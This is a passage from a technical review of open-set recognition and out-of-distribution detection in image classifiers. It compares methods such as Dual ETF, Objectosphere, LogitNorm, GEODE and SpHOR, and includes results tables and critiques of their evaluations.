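| What they tuned | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, other datasets | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, other datasets |
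|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 89.9 | 89.4 | 82.3 | 80.8 |
| Weights for 13 summary scores | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| A weight for every feature | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

The number of tuned weights wasn't the main cause of the inflation. Lee and Kang gave a linear classifier an input's distances to all classes, either in class order or sorted by size. Both versions contain the same numbers, but the classifier can tell which class each distance belongs to only when they are in class order. The inflation on ImageNet was 8.3 points with the distances in class order and 3.1 with them sorted.

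The critique barely applies to MahaVar. Its smallest distance and variance stay the same if the classes are reordered, so it can't be tuned to treat a particular class as less reliable, and it has only one constant to tune. Kim and Yoon also tuned α on one designated dataset for all tests, as is usual, whereas the results in the table come from tuning on each test dataset. Lee and Kang separately measured the inflation from the usual practice and found −0.02 points on ImageNet and 0.01 on CIFAR-100, though the check isn't entirely clean because the designated dataset is also one of the test sets. The critique applies more directly to the feature space singularity score described earlier, because Huang and colleagues chose its layer weights using unfamiliar images from each test.

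Lee and Kang also built a version without any constant, VarRatio, which compares the logarithms of the smallest distance and the variance. It had a higher average AUROC than Mahalanobis++ on 16 of 17 networks, so the benefit of the variance doesn't depend on tuning. But when the known classes came from CIFAR-100 and the unfamiliar images from the similar collections CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, VarRatio reached 76.5%, compared with 78.6% for the MLS.

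### Forcing the classes into the ideal arrangement

NECO and MahaVar use the trained network as it is. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlocking Better Closed-Set Alignment Based on Neural Collapse for Open-Set Recognition* that ordinary open-set networks only partly reach the ideal arrangement, so they designed a training loss, Dual ETF, to enforce it. ETF stands for equiangular tight frame, the mathematical name for the evenly spread directions.

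Training has two stages. The first uses the supervised contrastive loss mentioned earlier, plus a term that penalises class means whose angles differ from the ideal. The second stage freezes the network and trains the linear layer with cross-entropy and a matching penalty on the class weight vectors. The system rejects inputs by their MSP. (The printed formula subtracts the ideal angle from a cosine. Taken literally, it would push the class means together, so it is presumably a misprint, especially since the measured angles came close to the ideal.)

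The table compares training with and without the Dual ETF terms on the older benchmarks.

| Benchmark | AUROC, contrastive loss | AUROC, with Dual ETF | OSCR, contrastive loss | OSCR, with Dual ETF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 98.8 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 95.7 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| CIFAR+10 | 97.9 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR+50 | 97.0 | 98.4 | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| TinyImageNet | 79.6 | 85.6 | 74.3 | 79.8 |

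The gain was largest on TinyImageNet, where most of it came from the penalty on the class means. Without that penalty, the AUROC was 81.7%, compared with 85.0% when only the penalty on the weight vectors was removed.

These results are good evidence that the method works on small benchmarks, but weaker evidence for the explanation. The proof for unknown inputs assumes that their features follow a standard normal distribution regardless of training, so it does not show where training places them, which is the main question.

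### Weight vectors for classes without data

Some open-set methods reserve extra class weight vectors for unknown classes during training. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) show in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* that if no training image belongs to the reserved classes, these vectors end up pointing in the same direction, opposite to the average of the known class means. This happens because no image attracts the reserved vectors and every image repels them in the same way. The known classes still collapse and spread out evenly.

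With binary cross-entropy, the one-vs-rest loss from the previous section, the reserved vectors are exactly perpendicular to the weight vectors of the known classes at the theoretical optimum. With ordinary cross-entropy, the angle only approaches 90° as the loss nears its minimum. The table shows the average cosines in a ResNet-18 after 1,000 epochs. The theoretical values are 1 between reserved vectors and 0 between reserved and known-class vectors.

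| Known classes | Loss | Between reserved vectors | Between reserved and known vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of CIFAR-100 | Binary cross-entropy | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 50 of CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| 3 of CIFAR-10 | Binary cross-entropy | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 3 of CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 0.56 | −0.16 |

This result is not direct evidence for NECO, because it concerns weight vectors and not the features of unknown inputs. Neither the training nor the measurements used unknown images. A ResNet-18 normally has 512 features, and 50 evenly spread classes occupy 49 dimensions. That leaves 463 perpendicular dimensions, of which the reserved vectors take up one. The features of an unknown input could be perpendicular to both the known classes and the reserved vectors, or they could land on a known class.

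The reserved classes wouldn't reject much by themselves either. The network subtracts a bias from each logit, and the theorems show that the reserved biases grow without limit relative to the known ones as the loss approaches its minimum. The reserved logits then fall far below the others for every input. Methods that reserve such vectors therefore need some other way to raise the reserved logits for unknown inputs, such as training on artificial examples.

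### Can the known classes collapse too far?

Evenly spread classes are equally far apart whether or not they look alike, so cats end up as far from dogs as from trucks. Differences between individual dogs also disappear. Simon Kornblith and colleagues reported in 2021 that losses that separate the training classes more strongly can produce features that are less useful for other tasks. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* describes settings where more collapse on the training images was associated with worse results on new images and new tasks.

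Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, measured both effects in the same networks. They trained on 100 ImageNet classes and tested on eight other datasets, including birds, aircraft, flowers and pets. Each network has an encoder, which a loss term keeps from collapsing, followed by a projector made of two frozen layers arranged to encourage collapse. The table compares the encoder and the projector. Spread is the variation within classes relative to the variation between them, so a lower value means more collapse. The false-positive rate is for the energy score at 95% acceptance, and the last column is the error of a small classifier trained on the features to tell the new classes apart.

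| Network | Part | Spread | False-positive rate | Error on new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Encoder | 2.18 | 88% | 42% |
| VGG17 | Projector | 0.39 | 65% | 66% |
| ResNet-18 | Encoder | 1.76 | 86% | 48% |
| ResNet-18 | Projector | 0.34 | 70% | 63% |
| ViT-Tiny | Encoder | 5.77 | 91% | 53% |
| ViT-Tiny | Projector | 2.75 | 83% | 64% |

In every network, the more collapsed features were better for detecting unfamiliar images and worse for telling new classes apart. Collapse may not fully explain the better detection, though, since an ordinary ViT-Tiny had a lower spread than the projector (2.47) but a higher false-positive rate (90%).

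For open-set recognition, the detail a network discards as its classes collapse matters only if it distinguishes an unknown class from a known one. For example, a network trained to recognise dogs may learn to ignore snout length because it varies so much between breeds. If snout length is also what distinguishes a wolf from the dogs it most resembles, further collapse moves the wolf's features closer to the dog mean. Ignoring snout length does not make a photograph of a flower harder to distinguish from a dog.

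The evidence in this section mostly fits this distinction. NECO and VarRatio did well on images unlike the known classes, but both did worse than simple logit scores when the known classes came from CIFAR-100 and the unknown classes were similar to them. The Dual ETF results on TinyImageNet do not fit it, but that dataset's 180 unknown classes cover a wide range of objects. Training the same network to different degrees of collapse on the bird or aircraft sets of the Semantic Shift Benchmark would be a more direct test, because the unknown classes in those sets differ from the known ones only in details.

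## Training objectives that shape norms and angles

Neural collapse is a by-product of classifying the known classes, and ordinary cross-entropy has no term for unknown ones. Other training losses act directly on the lengths of feature vectors and the angles between them, which are the quantities the rejection scores measure.

### Background images and short vectors

An early way to prepare a network for unknown inputs was to collect background images, which belong to none of the known classes, and add an extra output for them. Dhamija, Günther and Boult took a different approach in 2018. They kept only the outputs for the K known classes and used ordinary cross-entropy for images of those classes. For a background image, they used

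loss = −(1/K) × (sum over known classes k of log p_k)

This loss is lowest when every class has a probability of 1/K. In a layer without bias, a feature vector of length zero achieves that, because all its logits are zero. But so does a long vector at right angles to every class weight vector. Their Objectosphere loss therefore adds a term for the length itself:

known image: λ × max(ξ − |f|, 0)²

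background image: λ × |f|²

Here λ is the weight of the term, and ξ is the length that known vectors should reach. With ξ = 10, a known vector of length 7 adds 9λ to the loss and one of length 12 adds nothing, while a background vector of length 3 adds 9λ. The term explicitly trains for the gap in length, which ordinary training produces in only some networks.

The method depends on which background images are used. If they look like a known class, training may shorten that class's vectors too, as in the magnitude collapse that van den Bergh and colleagues found. If they look unlike anything the system will meet later, they may not help.

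Abrahao (2026), in *GEODE*, studied which background images help in outlier exposure, a related method that also trains a network to spread its probabilities evenly on background images. A ResNet-18 learned the CIFAR-10 classes along with up to 29,850 background photographs. Abrahao grouped the photographs by the largest cosine between each photograph's feature vector and any class mean, then trained with one group at a time. The AUROC measures how well the network detects unseen classes similar to the known ones.

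| Background images | Number | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88.0% |
| Cosine 0.5 to 0.7 | 1,289 | 88.8% |
| Cosine 0.7 to 0.85 | 15,526 | 94.0% |
| Cosine above 0.85 | 13,035 | 94.5% |
| All | 29,850 | 94.1% |

Abrahao concludes that background images work by marking the edge of the known classes rather than by covering the space of possible unknowns. The table is consistent with this, but the group that barely helped was also less than a tenth the size of the other two. Abrahao acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

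### Removing length from the loss

LogitNorm, which Hongxin Wei and colleagues proposed in 2022, needs no background images. It removes the reward that cross-entropy gives to long feature vectors by dividing the logits by their own length before the softmax:

normalised logits = logits / (τ × length of the logit vector)

The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how sharply softmax separates the classes. After normalization, the logits (2, 1, 0) and (20, 10, 0) give the same loss. With τ = 0.1, both become about (8.9, 4.5, 0), which gives class 1 a probability of 98.9%. The network can therefore lower its loss only by changing the proportions between the logits.

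The normalisation applies only during training, so scores at test time can still use the original lengths, which may still differ between known and unknown inputs. If length doesn't affect the loss, the gradient is at right angles to the vector, so a gradient step makes the vector slightly longer. For example, a step of size 1 at right angles to (3, 4) increases its length from 5 to about 5.1. Vectors that training moves a lot could therefore grow more than others, although a real network updates its weights and not the vectors themselves.

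Abrahao retrained LogitNorm on CIFAR-10. Against similar unseen classes, it raised AUROC from 87.6% to 91.0% for the energy score and from 88.0% to 89.7% for the MSP, but lowered it from 90.6% to 89.7% for nearest neighbours. Abrahao also reports that LogitNorm gets worse with longer training and attributes this to interference with neural collapse.

### Synthetic unknowns

Background images are hard to choose well, so some methods make stand-ins for unknown inputs from the features of known ones. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, first train a network until its classes have largely collapsed, which takes about 70 epochs on CIFAR-10. They then blend pairs of feature vectors from different classes:

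blend = λ × (first vector) + (1 − λ) × (second vector)

If the collapsed class means have length m and lie at an angle θ to one another, the length of a blend of two means follows from

|blend|² = m² × [1 − 2λ(1 − λ)(1 − cos θ)]

With ten classes, the cosine of the angle θ between two class means is −1/9. An equal blend of two class means is therefore two-thirds as long as a class mean, and a 90:10 blend is 89% as long. Blends are thus shorter than known vectors even before any further training. They also lie between classes, where many unknown inputs similar to the known classes may fall.

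The second stage of training assigns each blend to one of several shells inside the radius of the known classes and penalises its distance from that shell. A small additional network learns to predict the shell, and another loss term turns the blends away from the class weight vectors. Wang and colleagues discard the additional network after training. (Their printed algorithm scales each blend to length 1 before measuring its distance from the centre and picks its shell at random, so it is unclear what the additional network could learn.)

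The table gives the AUROC in percent on similar unseen classes for *BootOOD* networks with different scores. The entropy score is high when the softmax probabilities are concentrated on few classes.

| Known classes | Feature norm | MSP | Entropy | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 88.3 | 87.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.1 | 82.3 | 83.1 | 82.0 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | 74.8 | 84.2 | 83.0 | 80.8 |

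The feature norm, which the method is designed to separate, did best on CIFAR-10 but worse than chance on CIFAR-100. That is hard to reconcile with what Wang and colleagues also found, that the norms of known and unknown images in CIFAR-100 overlap only narrowly.

The main comparison in *BootOOD* uses the best score for each dataset. The paper reports choosing it on validation images from known classes, but such images can't be used to measure how well a score rejects unknown classes. With the best score, *BootOOD* reached an AUROC of 83.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 81.6% for the MLS on an ordinary network. The terms that control feature length still seem to matter, because removing them lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-100 more than any other change.

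In GEODE, Abrahao makes synthetic unknowns by shuffling. For each feature separately, the method redistributes the values among the images in a batch, which produces combinations that no real image has. The loss then pulls each shuffled vector towards a target length:

target = 0.2 × s² × (average length of known vectors)

Here s is the largest cosine between the shuffled vector and any class mean. If known vectors have an average length of 10, a shuffled vector with s = 0.9 has a target of 1.6, and one with s = 0.1 has a target of 0.02. On CIFAR-10, another term penalises known vectors that are shorter than average, much as Objectosphere penalises those shorter than ξ.

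The vectors of similar unseen classes were about 84% as long as those of known classes, while GEODE's targets never exceed 20%. This conflicts with Abrahao's description of the targets as steering the shuffled vectors to where real unknown images lie. Because nearly all the targets are close to zero, GEODE resembles Objectosphere with artificial background images.

Shuffling also leaves the sum of the squared lengths in a full batch unchanged, because the batch still contains the same numbers. If every target were exactly zero, shortening the shuffled vectors would be the same as shortening the known ones. Part of GEODE's effect may come from this general penalty on length.

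On CIFAR-10, GEODE raised the AUROC of the energy score from 87.6% to 92.3% but lowered that of nearest neighbours from 90.6% to 89.0%. A network trained to predict image rotations as a side task, with no synthetic unknowns, reached 92.5% with the MSP. On CIFAR-100, GEODE beat ordinary training of the same length by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. The results for *BootOOD* and GEODE therefore do not show that synthetic unknowns can reliably replace real background images.

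Abrahao's tests also show that a training objective can work well with one score and badly with another. A method called PFS moves the features of background images into directions that don't affect the logits. On CIFAR-10, it reached 93.8% with the MSP but 14.4% with nearest neighbours, which is far below chance.

### A margin between class directions

The marginal one-vs-rest loss of Park and colleagues acts on angles, because it scales both feature vectors and prototypes to length 1. If θ_k is the angle between the feature vector and the prototype of class k, the yes-or-no probability of that class is

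p_k = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_k)), with z_k = s × cos θ_k

The constant s is a scale factor. Without a margin, the training loss is the one-vs-rest formula given earlier, with the correct class y in place of the predicted one.

A class's probability exceeds 50% when the feature vector is less than 90 degrees from its prototype. The classifier therefore gets every yes-or-no answer right for an image whose feature vector is 89 degrees from its own class's prototype and 91 degrees from all the others. Two prototypes only two degrees apart can meet this condition. The loss also pushes each prototype away from images of other classes, so the prototypes may drift together on the side of the sphere away from most images. It does not push prototypes directly away from each other.

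An angular margin m makes both requirements stricter. An image must be at most 90° − m from its own prototype and at least 90° + m from every other:

θ_y + m ≤ 90° and θ_k − m ≥ 90°

The angle between two prototypes can't be smaller than the difference between their angles to the same image, so it is at least

θ_k − θ_y ≥ (90° + m) − (90° − m) = 2m

With a margin of 10 degrees, the limits are 80 and 100 degrees, so the prototypes must be at least 20 degrees apart. This separation holds only for classes with training images that meet both conditions, and the loss encourages images to meet them but can't guarantee it.

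The one-vs-rest loss also keeps separating classes after softmax cross-entropy has nearly stopped. In both losses, the gradient on a wrong class's logit equals the probability assigned to that class. The softmax probability shrinks as the correct class's logit grows relative to the wrong one's, while the one-vs-rest probability depends only on the wrong class's own logit.

Suppose s is 16 and the cosine is 0.9 for the correct class and 0.1 for the only other class, so the logits are 14.4 and 1.6. Softmax gives the wrong class a probability of about 0.0003%, so the loss barely pushes the feature away from that class. The one-vs-rest loss gives it 83%, so the push stays strong until the angle passes 90 degrees. A margin keeps it strong at larger angles. At 100 degrees, the push is about 0.06 without a margin and 0.5 with a margin of 10 degrees.

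This continued push is what the Jacobian theory of Park and colleagues calls for.

### SpHOR: learning on a sphere

Bahavan and colleagues separate the learning of features from the training of the classifier. The first stage of their method, SpHOR, works as follows:

1. Alter each training image at random and smooth its label, which moves some of the probability from the correct class to the others.
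2. Create extra images with Mixup, which blends two images and their labels in the same random proportion.
3. Pass all the images through a ResNet-50 to get feature vectors, and through a linear layer that turns each into 1,024 numbers. Scale the result to length 1.
4. Compare it with the class directions, one learned vector of length 1 per class.

If cos_k is the cosine between the scaled vector and the direction of class k, the probability of the class is

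P_k = e^(cos_k / τ) / (sum of e^(cos_j / τ) over all known classes j)

and the loss is −(sum over k of S_k log P_k), where S_k is the share of class k in the smoothed and blended label. The temperature τ is 0.07.

A second term pushes the class directions towards right angles:

penalty = log(average over all pairs of classes of e^(c² / τ))

Here c is the cosine between two class directions. The penalty is zero if all directions are at right angles. A pair with a cosine of 0.3 or −0.3 contributes 3.6 to the average, compared with 1 for a pair at right angles. The sign makes no difference because the cosine is squared. Dual ETF instead pushes the directions toward the widest possible spread, which with 100 classes is almost the same as putting them at right angles.

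Bahavan and colleagues want each class to rely on its own features, so that an unknown class that shares a few features with a known one doesn't overlap with it in feature space. As with neural collapse, the network may discard similarities and details that would help identify a new class.

Label smoothing and Mixup change where the loss places images. The loss is lowest when the probabilities P equal the label shares S, if the geometry allows it. For the bird set, the smoothing coefficient is 0.3, so the correct species has a share of 0.7 and each of the other 99 has about 0.003. The cosine for the correct species then needs to exceed the others by only

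0.07 × log(0.7 / 0.003) ≈ 0.38

Without smoothing, a larger difference between the cosines would always lower the loss, so smoothing lets known images lie further from their class direction. Without smoothing, the two cosines for a blend of 60% of one species and 40% of another should differ by only 0.07 × log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.03. This target places the blend between the two species, which discourages the network from placing every ambiguous image near the centre of a known class.

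In the second stage, Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge discard the extra layer and the class directions, freeze the rest of the network, and train an ordinary linear classifier with cross-entropy on the feature vectors at their original length. They report in *Supplementary- SpHOR* that this gave a higher AUROC and OSCR on all datasets than normalising the features. SpHOR thus ignores length while learning the features but uses it to classify and reject images.

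### Two measures of separation

Bahavan and colleagues define two metrics to test whether a technique separates unknown images from known ones by the direction or the length of their feature vectors. Angular Separability is the largest cosine between an unknown test image's feature vector and that of any known test image, averaged over all unknown test images, so lower is better. Norm Separability is the AUROC of the feature norm used as a score, so higher is better.

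Angular Separability measures how close unknown images are to known ones, but not how close known images are to each other. A value of 0.7 is therefore good if images of the same class have cosines of 0.95, but poor if they have cosines of 0.6.

The table shows both metrics for SpHOR with and without the two techniques. The first number is Angular Separability and the second is Norm Separability in percent.

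| Technique | Birds | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.687 / 71.3 | 0.777 / 84.2 | 0.750 / 71.1 |
| Mixup | 0.634 / 65.4 | 0.692 / 72.5 | 0.672 / 55.8 |
| Label smoothing | 0.746 / 79.1 | 0.782 / 86.9 | 0.804 / 82.9 |
| Both | 0.712 / 78.7 | 0.727 / 90.4 | 0.720 / 85.0 |

On all three datasets, Mixup improved separation by angle but worsened separation by length, and label smoothing did the opposite. On the bird dataset, using both techniques gave nearly all of label smoothing's gain in separation by length, but separation by angle was slightly worse than with neither technique. On the car and aircraft datasets, using both improved both measures compared with using neither.

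The two metrics don't fully predict rejection. Averaged over the three datasets, with the MLS as the score, the results were:

| Technique | Accuracy | AUROC, easy | AUROC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 89.6% | 86.9% | 79.4% |
| Label smoothing | 89.0% | 90.2% | 79.1% |
| Mixup | 91.7% | 91.3% | 80.9% |
| Both | 92.6% | 93.0% | 83.2% |

Label smoothing alone helped with easy unknown classes but not hard ones, although it increased Norm Separability on every dataset. Mixup alone helped with both, even though it made the norm much less informative. Its gain may come from better angles, but also from higher accuracy.

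### Results with and without ImageNet pretraining

Bahavan and colleagues tested SpHOR on the Semantic Shift Benchmark, starting from either a network pretrained on ImageNet or random weights. Vaze and colleagues had avoided ImageNet because it overlaps with the unknown classes, but Bahavan and colleagues couldn't obtain the Places network from that study. The table gives the AUROC in percent on easy and hard unknown classes, with the MLS as the score.

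| Dataset | ImageNet pretraining | Cross-entropy with Mixup | Supervised contrastive | SpHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Yes | 86.2 / 78.0 | 88.5 / 75.4 | 91.7 / 83.3 |
| Birds | No | 70.2 / 63.7 | 87.9 / 77.1 | 87.5 / 77.5 |
| Cars | Yes | 87.3 / 82.4 | 90.9 / 79.3 | 94.1 / 83.1 |
| Cars | No | 87.4 / 77.8 | 75.2 / 65.7 | 93.0 / 81.1 |
| Aircraft | Yes | 87.3 / 75.3 | 83.0 / 79.9 | 91.5 / 81.1 |
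| Aircraft | No | 84.4 / 78.4 | 82.6 / 77.7 | 89.7 / 81.5 |

SpHOR did best in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception is the easy bird test without pretraining, where the supervised contrastive loss did slightly better. SpHOR still had a higher OSCR on that test (76.7% against 71.7%) because it classified 82.7% of the known birds correctly, compared with 77.8% for the contrastive network.

Pretraining raised SpHOR's AUROC on the hard birds by almost six points, but had little effect on the hard aircraft. Some of the gain on birds may come from species that the network had already seen in ImageNet. The results without pretraining are therefore safer evidence, and SpHOR still leads on cars and aircraft in those results.

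A third comparison avoids the leak by starting from a network trained on Places. Bahavan and colleagues ran it in *SmoothOperator*, with smaller images and shorter training. With the MSP as the score, SpHOR had an AUROC of 80.8% on easy birds and 72.2% on hard ones, compared with 73.2% and 68.4% for cross-entropy. Its gains over cross-entropy on the easy and hard splits were 7.5 and 2.9 points for aircraft, and 2.7 and 1.9 points for cars.

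The penalty that pushes class directions toward right angles isn't the main source of SpHOR's advantage. Without the penalty and without pretraining, its AUROC was 2.3 points lower on the hard birds but 1.1 points higher on the hard aircraft. The class means of the bird test images were already 77 degrees apart on average without the penalty, and 81 degrees with it.

SpHOR is also less sensitive to the choice of score. Bahavan and colleagues measured how much OSCR varied across the MLS, PostMax, NNGuide and nearest-neighbour scores. On the easy tests, the standard deviation was 1.0 point for SpHOR, 5.7 for the supervised contrastive loss and 6.0 for cross-entropy. This comparison leaves out the energy score, whose AUROC on the birds with ImageNet pretraining was 83.8% on the easy classes and 76.7% on the hard ones, about seven to eight points below the MLS.

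The first stage also works better with small batches than the supervised contrastive loss, which compares every image in a batch with every other and typically needs large batches. SpHOR compares each image only with the class directions. On aircraft, without Mixup, reducing the batch from 64 images to 16 lowered the contrastive method's OSCR from 72.4% to 62.9%, while SpHOR's rose from 78.7% to 81.8%.

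On the older benchmarks, SpHOR's AUROC was only about one point above that of the improved cross-entropy recipe of Vaze and colleagues, at 94.5% on CIFAR-10 and 84.1% on TinyImageNet. The AUROC reported for Dual ETF was higher on both.

### SmoothOperator: a smoothing coefficient for each image

SpHOR smooths the labels of all images by the same amount. In *SmoothOperator*, Bahavan and colleagues vary the amount with how clearly the network recognises each image. Their argument starts by splitting the loss for one image into two parts:

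loss = −(1/τ) × (sum over k of S_k cos_k) + log(sum over k of e^(cos_k / τ))

The first part, called alignment, pulls the image towards the classes in its label. The second, called uniformity, pushes it away from all class directions, most strongly from the nearest. The label shares S_k appear only in the first part, so label smoothing changes how strongly each class direction attracts the image but not the push. The supervised contrastive loss splits the same way, with other images in place of class directions.

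To set the coefficient, an extra linear classifier learns alongside the network without influencing its features. For each training image, it gives a value u, the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the correct one. The smoothing coefficient is

ε_i = 2ε / (1 + e^(αu))

where ε is the usual coefficient and α controls how much the value varies. The coefficient always lies between 0 and 2ε, and α = 0 restores the usual smoothing. With ε = 0.3 and α = 3, three images would get these values:

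| Image | Correct class | Strongest wrong class | u | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.90 | 0.05 | −0.85 | 0.56 |
| Ambiguous | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Misclassified | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

The misclassified image gets the least smoothing, so it gets the strongest pull towards its class. The clear image already lies in the right place and gets a weaker pull. This should make the classes more compact where they are most likely to overlap. A possible drawback is that a training image with a wrong label also gets a strong pull towards the wrong class.

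For a Mixup image, the method blends the two original images' values of u in the same proportion as the images. Bahavan and colleagues choose α using images from a different collection as stand-ins for unknown classes, such as cars when the known classes are birds, so the choice doesn't depend on the real unknown classes.

They added the method to SpHOR, SpHOR without Mixup, the supervised contrastive loss and a version of that loss with Mixup, all starting from Places. The reported gains of "up to 4.7%" are relative. The largest raised the OSCR on hard aircraft from 64.5% to 67.5%, with the supervised contrastive loss and PostMax. The gains for SpHOR with the MLS were smaller:

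| Dataset | Easy OSCR, before | Easy OSCR, after | Hard OSCR, before | Hard OSCR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 67.9% | 68.7% | 60.3% | 61.0% |
| Aircraft | 78.3% | 78.5% | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| Cars | 86.2% | 87.0% | 78.3% | 78.7% |

Each figure is an average of three training runs, and the standard deviation between runs was often as large as the gain. The gain appears in most settings but is too small to matter much in any of them.

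Most of the improvement comes from smoothing more as training goes on, while choosing the right coefficient for each image seems to help a little. As the network becomes more confident, u falls for most images and the average smoothing rises, for example from 0.3 to 0.52 for SpHOR on birds. Bahavan and colleagues tested the effect of treating images differently by giving every image in a batch the batch's average coefficient. Across all four losses, three datasets and four scores, the full method improved OSCR by about 0.6 points on easy classes and 0.5 on hard ones. Using batch averages reduced these gains by only 0.18 and 0.05 points. Reversing the coefficients, so that the clearest images got the least smoothing, reduced them by 0.25 and 0.34 points.

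The separability metrics are consistent with this. The method raised Norm Separability by an average of 2.9 points on easy classes and 1.6 on hard ones, but made Angular Separability worse by less than 0.005. This is a milder version of the trade-off that label smoothing showed in SpHOR. Known classes became more compact in 11 of 12 combinations of loss and dataset and moved further apart in all 12, but unknown images moved slightly closer in angle to their nearest known image.

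## How closely unknown rejection follows classification accuracy

The losses in the previous section are meant to make unknown inputs stand out. In 2021, Vaze and colleagues asked how well an ordinary classifier could reject unknown inputs without such a loss, if it was trained well. They found that stronger classifiers did better with new classes, though one might expect them to overfit to their known classes. This result changed how researchers judge open-set methods.

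### The correlation

Vaze and colleagues trained the standard small network on the older benchmarks with three methods. The first was cross-entropy, with the MSP as the score. The other two were versions of Adversarial Reciprocal Point Learning (ARPL), which learns a point for each known class to represent everything outside that class, and counts an input as known if it lies far from at least one of these points. One of these versions, ARPL+CS, also trains on generated stand-ins for unknown classes. Across methods and datasets, the correlation between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC was 0.95, where 1 means that all results lie on a rising straight line.

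That figure mixes easy datasets with hard ones. In MNIST, known digits are easy to classify and unknown ones are easy to reject, while both tasks are hard in TinyImageNet. This mixture would produce a correlation between accuracy and unknown rejection even if better classifiers were no better at rejecting unknown inputs within any one dataset.

Tests with a single dataset avoid this problem. Vaze and colleagues tested networks of many designs, all trained to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The correlation between classification accuracy and unknown rejection was 0.88 for the hard unknown classes and 0.63 for the easy ones. Within the ResNet family, it was 0.99 for the hard classes and 1.00 for the easy ones. More accurate ResNets were reliably better at rejecting unknown classes, though a correlation doesn't measure how much better.

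### What better training was worth

Earlier papers had reported an AUROC of 57.7% for the MSP on TinyImageNet, not far above chance. The figure came from a 2018 study by Lawrence Neal and colleagues, whose public code trained the networks for only 30 epochs. Vaze and colleagues improved this baseline step by step. From the third row of the table on, each row builds on the one above it.

| Training and score | Accuracy | AUROC | OSCR |
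|---|---|---|---|
| 30 epochs, MSP (2018 study) | – | 57.7% | – |
| 100 epochs, MSP | 64.3% | 68.9% | 51.4% |
| MLS instead of MSP | 64.3% | 69.6% | 50.7% |
| 200 epochs, smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 74.8% | 64.3% |
| Stronger image augmentation | 79.8% | 76.6% | 67.3% |
| 600 epochs | 82.5% | 78.2% | 70.3% |
| Small weight updates at the start | 82.5% | 78.4% | 70.3% |
| Label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% | 74.3% |
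| Five networks combined | 85.3% | 84.0% | 76.1% |

A single network reached 83.0%, a gain of 25 points. Vaze and colleagues attribute the first 11 points to longer training. They chose the augmentation and label smoothing settings by accuracy on a held-out fifth of the known training images, so the recipe needs no examples from unknown classes.

Accuracy and AUROC also rose together across these steps, with a correlation of 0.93, but AUROC did not rise in proportion to accuracy. Doubling the training time and changing the schedule added 13.4 points of accuracy and 5.2 points of AUROC. Label smoothing added only 1.7 points of accuracy but 4.6 points of AUROC, so it probably helps rejection in some way besides raising accuracy. This advantage may be specific to TinyImageNet, because tuning on the other benchmarks selected no label smoothing.

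### Specialised methods against the better baseline

The stronger baseline removed most of the specialised methods' apparent lead. OSRCI, the method from the 2018 study, generates images that resemble the known classes without belonging to them, and trains the classifier to put these in an extra class. OpenHybrid trains a second model alongside the classifier to estimate how common each feature vector is. The table gives the AUROC in percent, and the last column gives the average over all six older benchmarks.

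| Method | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, as earlier papers reported it | 67.7 | 57.7 | 79.0 |
| OSRCI | 69.9 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| OSRCI, improved training | 87.2 | 62.6 | 86.6 |
| OpenHybrid | 95.0 | 79.3 | 93.4 |
| ARPL+CS | 91.0 | 78.2 | 93.0 |
| ARPL+CS, improved training | 93.9 | 82.5 | 94.5 |
| MLS, improved training | 93.6 | 83.0 | 94.6 |

With similar training, ARPL+CS and the MLS performed almost identically, so much of the earlier gap came from comparing new methods with an undertrained baseline. The comparison with OpenHybrid is less direct because its developers trained it for 10,000 epochs. Vaze and colleagues got much worse results in their own shorter runs, so the table shows OpenHybrid's published figures.

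The new training recipe also helped OSRCI, but left it 20 points behind the MLS on TinyImageNet. Good training doesn't make every method equal.

On the Semantic Shift Benchmark, the MLS beat ARPL on birds and aircraft and did slightly worse on ImageNet. In their 2024 comparison of open-set recognition and OOD detection, Wang and colleagues added outlier exposure, the training with background images described earlier. They used the MLS as the score and a ResNet-50 throughout. The table gives the AUROC in percent for easy and hard unknown classes.

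| Training | ImageNet | Birds | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 80.3 / 75.1 | 88.3 / 79.3 | 94.0 / 82.2 | 90.7 / 82.6 |
| ARPL | 79.9 / 74.6 | 83.5 / 75.5 | 94.8 / 83.6 | 87.0 / 77.7 |
| Outlier exposure, scene photographs | 82.4 / 75.6 | 79.2 / 73.8 | 91.0 / 78.7 | 88.4 / 79.2 |
| Outlier exposure, web photographs | 79.4 / 72.6 | 75.2 / 70.3 | 84.0 / 71.3 | 74.2 / 66.6 |

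Outlier exposure was the best method on the small benchmarks, where it raised the AUROC of the MSP on CIFAR-10 from 91.8% to 96.3%, but it lowered the score on every bird, car and aircraft test. Wang and colleagues found that its success depended on how closely the background images resembled the unknown test images, and closely matching background images are hard to find for large datasets.

The first two rows don't independently confirm the 2021 results, because two of the researchers worked on both papers and most of the bird and aircraft figures are nearly identical.

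Vaze and colleagues ask in their title whether a good closed-set classifier is all you need, and they conclude only that they lack the evidence to say no. Their result raised the standard for new methods, but such methods can still help, since SpHOR later beat cross-entropy on the same benchmark.

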